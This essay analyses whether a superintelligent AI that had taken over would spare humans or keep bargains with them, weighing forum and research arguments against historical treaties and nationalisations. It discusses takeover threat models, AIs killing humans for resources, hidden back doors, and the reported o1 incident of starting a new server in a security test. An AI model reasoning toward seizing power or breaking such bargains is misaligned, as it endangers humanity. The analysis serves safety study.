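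LessWrong commenters raised several objections to the comparison in *The Sun is big*. One said that Arnault has given away around $100 million. Yudkowsky replied that Arnault spends that money on his own purposes. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend it on. Other commenters replied that humans are not a random cause, because they already exist and are asking to keep something they have. This makes an AI more likely to consider them, but not more likely to decide in their favour.

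A superintelligence might also be satisfied with much less than the whole Sun. Yudkowsky thinks companies would keep replacing such easygoing AIs with more ambitious ones, which solve harder problems and earn more. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, the server o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so o1 found a way to start a new one that printed the answer.

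One commenter gave the Go program AlphaGo as a counterexample. Once its win is secure, AlphaGo often gives away points, because its goal is to win, not to win by a lot. Go programs that aim for the largest margin play much more ruthlessly. So an AI can be extremely capable without wanting everything it can get, but only if its goal has a natural stopping point. Even one superintelligence among many could still take all the sunlight if its goal had no such stopping point and nobody restrained it.

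Yudkowsky says his essay addresses only the argument from size, and he is right that it fails. In the worked example, an AI that doesn't care about humans and has nothing to lose by attacking stays tempted to attack, however rich it becomes.

But the same reasoning applies to attacking. Another commenter argued, much as Salib did about Guatemala, that even an easy attack is worthwhile only if the attacker gains more than it loses, and counted damage to its reputation with other AIs as a loss. Someone replied that sufficiently advanced weapons would let an attacker kill at almost no loss to itself. That might be true of losses from human resistance, but the weapons would not prevent other AIs from drawing conclusions about the attacker.

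### What sparing people would cost

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would destroy humanity for its resources. Soares recalls a rough calculation that burning everything alive on a square metre of Earth yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. That would give an AI confined to Earth ten extra days of energy, but an AI that had captured all the Sun's output would collect as much in less than a thousandth of a second.

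*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a web supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, likewise emphasizes the early stages. An AI starts on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into space probes. Leaving Earth intact would slow it down, and galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that an AI would mainly lose time by sparing humans, but he thinks the loss would be very small. In a comment on Soares's post, he guesses that killing humans would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources. He thinks the most important effect is that industry growing at full speed would wreck the climate. Avoiding this would probably delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

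Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives similar figures. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth. At Ord's rate, a month's delay would reduce them by one part in 60 billion, which is consistent with both estimates.

If humans take up so few resources, very slight regard for them might be enough. Christiano calculates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People willingly spend more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, so it might well care a little about the civilization that created it.

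Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even slightly about humans, and to keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human goals. Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, while a commenter on his notes puts it at 10–15%. Nobody has evidence that could settle this. People have many peculiar concerns that take few resources to satisfy, but they acquired them very differently from how an AI would.

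Christiano and Greenblatt both think that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but neither expects a takeover to be safe. Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25%. Many of those deaths would come from the takeover itself, because an AI that was not yet overwhelmingly strong might find it easier to win by killing people. This fits the worked example, where an AI with a high discount rate attacks while it is still weak.

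### A month in a race

Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. A month's delay makes almost no difference to what AIs as a whole will eventually own, but it can make a large difference to which of them owns it. In an economy that doubles every year, an AI that held back for a month to spare people would be 5.6% smaller than a rival that didn't. That loss is more than three billion times the one part in 60 billion that AIs as a whole would lose from the same delay.

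Impatience has much the same effect. If an AI discounts the future at the rate its economy grows, a month's delay makes all its plans worth 5.6% less today. Greenblatt gives impatience and racing as two reasons why an AI that cares slightly about people might not save them, though an impatient AI would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to make deals. His third reason is that a clever AI might never get round to such a minor priority. Human organizations are bad at tiny tasks unrelated to their main work, although an AI reorganizing a whole planet might find it easier to fit them in.

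Soares does not expect a long race, because he thinks one AI is likely to gain a decisive lead quickly. The two main reasons to expect restraint are that an AI has time to wait and that it could lose other AIs' trust, but these tend to apply in different scenarios. A single dominant AI could wait a month but would have no other AIs on Earth whose trust it could lose, while many AIs might be racing each other. People would be safest among AIs that could agree to slow down together but could not agree on a rule for robbing only humans.

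Assadi gives reasons to doubt that AIs would coordinate perfectly. Each may conceal its strength to bargain better, and none can easily bind its future self. Letting others inspect its code may not help much, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce an agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it, and weaker parties might be unable to check for one. These difficulties would make a pact to rob only humans harder to trust, but they would also make it harder for AIs to end a race.

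### What slight regard would protect

An AI that cared only whether people survived could take their property and almost everything else, because keeping people alive takes little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 billion watts. That is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Greenblatt likewise says that an AI that cares slightly about humans might boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources, compared with something under a billionth for preserving Earth. Sheltering or scanning people might satisfy the AI's slight preference for human survival while using fewer resources, but it would still break the bargain.

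An AI might also want something that only resembles people. Soares suggests it could replace humans with an improved version, much as people who preserved nature might still redesign it to suit their tastes. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's essay worried more about an AI that kept people alive in conditions worse than death.

The fear of losing other AIs' trust would protect property more directly, because keeping people in a shelter would not reassure AIs that owned property.

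### Whether the penalty keeps up

In the worked example, an AI's regard for humans can take the place of lost trust. If the AI would give up one millionth of whatever it owned to leave people alone, it would stop being tempted after about 32 years. If it would give up only a fixed amount of less than 80, it would stay tempted forever. People who say an AI would care "a little" often don't specify which they mean.

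A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. It would therefore give up as many as eight million stars to spare eight billion people. The AI would certainly leave a gap in its solar collectors for Earth, since it would lose less than a billionth of one star's output.

But a year's delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. If each has 100 billion stars, the AI would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to save everyone. Whether keeping humans is a small sacrifice therefore depends on whether the AI compares the loss with everything it will own or with a fixed value it puts on people.

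Some penalties for betraying humans might grow even if the AI didn't care about humans. On AXRP, Filan suggested that humans could do more damage as the AIs' possessions became more valuable, though the AIs might also protect those possessions better. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought a superintelligence might give up a few resources to spare humans, since killing its creators could make it look untrustworthy to any alien superintelligences it met later. Its reputation would affect all its future dealings, while Earth would make up less and less of its wealth. But the aliens might not exist, or might think that how an AI treats humans has no bearing on whether it keeps its word to equals.

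Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a reward that people could set higher than what an AI would lose by sparing them. A human civilization that had built a friendly superintelligence could later run many simulations of worlds like ours. If an AI in a simulation took over but left people free, the civilization would give it ten real planets. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would lose one planet by sparing humans if its world was real, and gain ten if it was simulated. An AI that valued every planet equally should spare humans if it thought the chance of being in such a simulation was above 1 in 11.

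Matolcsi accepts that an AI might lose much more than a planet by delaying. If alien civilizations are expanding towards us, an AI that delays for a year could lose up to one part in 100 million of what it could otherwise reach. The simulators would then have to offer more, and Matolcsi thinks enough people would commit resources for them to offer one part in ten million.

Soares objects that success may be too unlikely. If it required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the survivors wouldn't have enough resources to secure even one star for the worlds that failed. They might also prefer to use their resources for something else. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance is that of success by any civilization similar to ours, which could be much higher. The argument also depends on an AI giving up real resources because of simulators it has never seen, so relying on the argument would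 be unwise.

Leaving people free could also expose the AI to a loss that grows with its wealth. Soares points out that a civilization that has built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten everything the first one owned. In the worked example, if that risk amounted to a loss of 1% or more of the AI's wealth, it would offset the loss of trust, and the temptation would never fade.

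A commenter replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, which would take few resources compared with feeding that person. The guards would remove the threat, but people would be unable to resist if the AI later changed its mind about their property.

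## What past bargains between growing and shrinking parties show

Nobody has yet made a bargain with a superintelligence, but people have often made lasting bargains in which one side later far outgrew the other. Five such cases give a rough test of the predictions.

| Bargain | What became of the weaker side's share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US treaties with Native American nations, 1778–1871 | Fell from most of the country's land to about 2.5% by 1934 | The US rewrote or broke many of them |
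| Robinson treaties in Canada, 1850 | Payments stuck at $4 a person since 1875 | The Crown paid the $4 but neglected its promise to raise it |
| India's payments to former princes, from about 1950 | Fell from under 2% of central government spending to under 0.2% | Parliament abolished them in 1971 |
| Foreign companies' investments in developing countries | Varied | Governments seized many in the 1960s and 1970s, then very few |
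| Dutch water-board bond, 1648 | Now about €11 a year | The board's successor still pays |

### Treaties with Native American nations

After independence, the United States acquired land from Native American nations by treaty. In return, a nation typically received annual payments, goods, hunting rights and a smaller territory reserved for its own use. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021) argue in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy* that the early government bought land because seizing it would have cost more. The government had little money and no standing army, and the nations were arguably better armed. In 1792, Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war on behalf of a few intruding settlers would cost other taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth.

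*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) models the choice between fighting and negotiating. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that, in this model, each side compares the losses and effort that each option would involve. Better weapons make fighting easier, while clear ownership of land makes negotiating easier.

Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply and treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* puts the end of the peaceful period closer to 1830.

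A standing army is one likely reason for the change. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but a standing army let them lobby for federal troops instead. Officers also needed battles to win promotion. Another proposed reason is that the nations of the Great Plains followed the bison herds, so their land claims were less clear. Carlos and colleagues give reason to doubt this, since Indigenous nations generally knew where their boundaries lay and could go to war when others ignored them.

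Much of the pressure came from growth in the settler population, which rose from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, or by about 2.8% a year. Carlos and colleagues find that the more densely settlers lived in neighbouring counties, the sooner a county's land changed hands.

The terms of the treaties worsened before battles became more common than treaties. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used software to compare the language of about 600 treaties and agreements from 1784 to 1911. They became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger. In 1871, the president lost the power to make such treaties, but this made little difference to the terms. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, similarly concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the price of land. This fits Fearon's argument that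 a rising side will offer only as much as it needs to. (Carlos and colleagues add a caution, which is that more settlers nearby may also have made the land more valuable and so raised its price.)

Fearon's theory also implies that a declining side may fight while it still has a chance. The Shawnee leader Tecumseh did so, building a confederacy to stop further land sales and joining the British in the War of 1812. After that war, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, Native nations rarely had any choice but to sell their land, and US officials often got their consent by fraud or duress.

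Some of the worst breaches happened where land had suddenly become more valuable. The Cherokee were successful farmers in Georgia, and prospectors found gold on part of their territory around 1830. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state kept trying to drive them out. In 1835, a small group of Cherokee signed away the land in a treaty that Carlos and colleagues consider invalid under both Cherokee and US law. The army then marched the remaining Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma.

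In California, US commissioners signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that would have left more than 100 Native nations with about 8.5 million of their 75 million acres. The Senate refused to ratify even these. One of California's senators explained that the reservations contained valuable minerals and that the whole US Army could not have kept miners out.

Michigan shows the opposite pattern. Officials pressed Indigenous communities there to move west, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. Carlos and colleagues think the others managed to stay partly because the soil and climate made settlers less eager for their land.

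By the late nineteenth century, the Native nations were no longer a serious military threat, and the United States could have left them their remaining land at little loss to itself. When Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, it agreed to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, according to *1871* in American Indian magazine. But from 1887 the government divided many reservations into private plots and sold much of the rest. Indigenous holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934, or from about 7% of the land in the contiguous United States to 2.5%.

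So the temptation did not fade as the nations weakened and their share shrank. In the worked example of an AI's changing temptation, it fades only if the penalty for a breach grows as the stronger side gets richer. The United States faced little penalty of this kind, and the land kept gaining value.

### Did removal cost the United States its good name?

Assadi accepts that Americans took an unusually large share of Indigenous property, but doubts that this served American interests. Jefferson had hoped that Indigenous people would farm more intensively and so need less land, which would let settlers take the rest without harming them. The Cherokee did farm this way, but President Andrew Jackson decided to remove them anyway. Assadi blames his decision on racist ideology and on the government's inability to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Assadi argues that removal made other nations less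 willing to trust American offers, and so made later wars worse.

The rise in battles after 1840 is consistent with this, but equally consistent with the effect of a standing army. If Assadi is right about the harm, the case shows that such harm may not be enough to prevent a breach. Georgia's settlers got the land, while other Americans paid for most of the later wars. A group of AIs could have the same problem if one of them could seize human property and leave the others to suffer most of the loss of trust.

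Assadi's larger argument, that AIs would spare humans for fear of being next, faces a more serious difficulty. Carlos and colleagues point out that settlers' property rights grew stronger while Indigenous rights grew weaker. Americans took Indigenous land for more than a century, but most citizens didn't fear for their own farms, because everyone could see who belonged to the group losing land, and citizens apparently trusted a rule that protected only insiders.

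### The Robinson treaties

In 1850, the Anishinaabe of the upper Great Lakes ceded more than 100,000 square kilometres to the British Crown in the two Robinson treaties. The Crown wanted to open the region to mining, and the Anishinaabe had recently occupied a mine to protest against licences the Crown had issued without their consent.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024) describes the terms. Under other treaties of the time, the Crown paid about $10 a person each year. Robinson had less to spend, and officials thought the land was mostly barren, so he offered two lump sums of £2,000 and annual payments that came to between $1.60 and $1.70 a person. In return for accepting less, the Anishinaabe got a promise that the annual payments would rise if the land ever produced enough for the Crown to increase them without a loss. The payments could rise to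 £1 a person (about $4 at the time), or higher if the Crown chose.

On paper, this protected the weaker side well against being left behind by growth, but the government has raised the payments only once, to $4 in 1875, after years of demands from the chiefs. They are still $4, although the region now includes the mining city of Sudbury. Trial evidence suggested that the treaties had about 43,500 beneficiaries in 2017, so the payments would cost the government only about $174,000 a year. If the payment per person had grown by 5% a year from 1875, it would have reached about $5,700 by 2024.

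The Crown therefore kept the part of the bargain that stayed cheap and neglected the part that required it to raise payments as the economy grew. We would expect this under the keep condition once the Crown had the land and no longer needed the Anishinaabe as military allies. As the economy grew, the Crown saved more each year by not raising the payments, while the Anishinaabe had little left to withhold.

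The Anishinaabe eventually turned to the courts, and in 2024 Canada's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Crown had dishonourably broken the treaties. The treaties did not entitle the Anishinaabe to a fixed share of revenue, but the Crown had to consider increasing its payments regularly and decide on increases honourably, and judges could review its decisions. ABlawg (2024), a Canadian legal blog, quotes the court's finding that the Crown had been "a patently unreliable and untrustworthy treaty partner".

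The Lake Huron group had already settled for $10 billion in compensation. The Lake Superior group asked for $35.7 billion, but negotiations failed and the Crown set the amount at $3.6 billion. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice let that amount stand in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). One chief gave an estimated value of $135 billion for the resources taken from the group's territory (APTN News, *Robinson Superior Treaty Settlement was doomed to fail, suggests Gull Bay chief*), and the Crown's amount is less than 3% of that.

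This is the most encouraging of the five cases, because a much stronger party paid billions for a promise it could have continued to ignore. But it paid about 150 years late, and only because its own courts could order it to. For part of that time, from 1927 to 1951, Canadian law also made it an offence to raise money for Indigenous land claims without the government's permission.

Most Canadian treaties had no clause for raising payments. Members of the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation still receive $5 a year under Treaty 8, signed in 1899. They are suing for more, and their chief says their ancestors expected the benefits to keep their value (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). The government has paid the amount written in the treaty, but inflation has made it almost worthless. In a fast-growing economy, an AI could likewise keep paying people the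 fixed amount they had agreed to, even after it had lost most of its value.

### India's privy purses

Under British rule, India had more than 500 princely states, which covered about two fifths of its territory. Assadi cites them as evidence that conquerors often leave property alone, since some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. When the British left, the new Indian government persuaded the princes within its borders to give up their states. In return, it promised many of them annual tax-free payments, called privy purses, and wrote the promise into the constitution.

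The payments started at about 58 million rupees a year, between 1% and 2% of the central government's spending. By 1970, they had fallen to about 48 million rupees (roughly $6 million), partly because heirs often received less than their predecessors. Government spending had risen about tenfold, so the princes were getting less than 0.2% of it.

Prime Minister Indira Gandhi tried to abolish the payments anyway. In 1970, a constitutional amendment failed in the upper house of parliament by less than one vote. The president then withdrew recognition from the princes, but the Supreme Court ruled this unlawful. Gandhi won a landslide election in March 1971, and by the end of that year parliament had amended the constitution to end the payments.

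In terms of the keep condition, the princes had delivered almost everything at the start. India would not lose their territory by refusing to pay them, so it gained almost nothing by continuing, and even a tiny prize was enough to justify breaking the bargain. The prize was more political than financial, since Gandhi was campaigning against inherited privilege and several princes supported rival parties. India went on paying its ordinary lenders, who evidently did not take the princes' treatment as a sign that India would stop paying them too.

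The constitution delayed the breach by little more than a year, because a large enough majority could amend it. The case also suggests a gap in the argument that a superintelligence would spare people because doing so would take almost none of its resources. It might still end the bargain if it had some other reason to.

### Nationalizations of foreign companies

A company that wants to build a mine abroad can demand good terms because it can build elsewhere. Once the mine exists, the company cannot move it, and the government can demand more or seize it. The company may be much richer than the country, but the government is stronger inside its own borders. The economist Raymond Vernon called this loss of bargaining power the obsolescing bargain, and Thomas and Worrall's advice to invest gradually addresses the same problem.

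Stephen Kobrin found 511 acts between 1960 and 1976 in which developing countries forced foreign companies to give up their property. He counted all the takings in one industry, country and year as a single act. The acts involved 76 countries and 1,535 firms. In a later update, the yearly number peaked at 83 in 1975 and had dropped to 17 by 1979. Michael Minor extended the count to 1992 and found very few acts in the 1980s and none in the last years of the period.

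The rise fits the theory fairly well. Many of these countries were newly independent and were training their own people to run the mines and oilfields, so they had less to lose when the foreigners left. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which made oilfields much more valuable to seize. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin later found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when the price was high and political institutions were weak. Kobrin also found that most governments were selective about what they seized. A factory that depended on its parent company for technology and customers was a less attractive target than a mine.

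Economists disagree about why the takings stopped, and the explanations have different implications for AI. Developing countries needed new investment after the debt crisis of the early 1980s, so they had more to gain from a good reputation. If that was the main reason, the case supports the idea that future benefits can restrain a stronger party. Investment treaties, which let companies take governments to international arbitration, may also have helped.

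But Kobrin emphasized that governments had become better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so they could get much of what they wanted without seizing anything. Many governments had also already taken the most tempting targets. If this is why seizures became rarer, companies had not become much safer. A superintelligence might likewise leave people as the legal owners of their companies while taking most of the profits.

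Later data suggest that governments had become less tempted to seize foreign assets because of circumstances that could change back, not just because they had learned that seizure was against their interests. Christopher Hajzler's count for 1993 to 2006 shows a modest revival in seizures, with a large share in oil and mining. Bolivia and Venezuela took control of foreign oil and gas projects in the 2000s, when prices were rising again.

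### A bond from 1648

In 1648, a Dutch water board that maintained a dike on the river Lek borrowed 1,000 guilders, several years' wages for a labourer. It promised to pay 5% interest forever. The board's successor still pays whoever presents the original bond, which is now at Yale University. The rate has since fallen to 2.5%, so the interest is 25 guilders a year, or about €11. In 2015, a Yale curator collected twelve years of interest, about €136.

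The water board gains almost nothing by paying, but refusing would also gain it almost nothing and would bring bad publicity. Larger Dutch debts were not paid in full. After Napoleon annexed the Netherlands in 1810, his government cut interest payments on the national debt to a third.

Yale's bond is weak evidence that small debts are safe, because people hear about the handful of such bonds that still pay interest and rarely about the rest. It shows that a promise can outlast several changes of government when keeping it costs less than disputing it. But the €11 it pays is no longer enough to support anyone. If people held most of their wealth in shares or land, their claims would grow with the economy and become more worth taking, so their position would be closer to that of the Anishinaabe or the Cherokee than to Yale's.

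### How far the comparison holds

These five cases are not a representative sample, because historians and lawyers pay more attention to bargains that end in a war or a lawsuit than to those that both sides keep. Assadi points out that even the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors did not take everything from the peoples they conquered. Assadi thinks the amount taken tends to depend on how far apart the two societies are.

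Assadi's most extreme example is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants and sent most of the survivors to a small island. Assadi says the colonists had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with. That is disputable, because a colonial envoy persuaded the last groups still fighting to stop, and some historians think he made promises the colony then broke. If Assadi's general rule is right, it offers little reassurance unless AIs join human society gradually, because a superintelligence that arrived suddenly could be much further ahead of humans than the British were of the Tasmanians.

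Carvalho also calls the devastation of Indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcomes of AI, but is mainly concerned with what human elites might do with the technology. In one respect, colonialism matches that concern more closely than it matches a superintelligence bargaining with humans, because both sides are human.

In each of these cases, the stronger side included people who sympathized with the weaker one. Some white communities in Michigan supported their Indigenous neighbours' petitions against removal, and Canadian judges ruled against their own government. An AI that gave no weight to human welfare would have no such sympathizers inside it. But racism and party politics caused some of these breaches, and an AI might have neither motive. It might also be less likely to keep paying an old debt out of habit. The Indian and Dutch cases are therefore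 poor guides to how an AI that acts on calculation would behave, while the American and Canadian ones, where land and revenue were at stake, are probably better.

Courts and voters also take time to act, and growth in all of these cases was slow compared with an AI boom. The American settler population took 90 years to grow about thirteenfold. An economy growing by 30% a year would do that in less than ten. The Lake Superior Anishinaabe filed their claim in 2001 and won in the Supreme Court in 2024. Over those 23 years, such an economy would grow about 400-fold.
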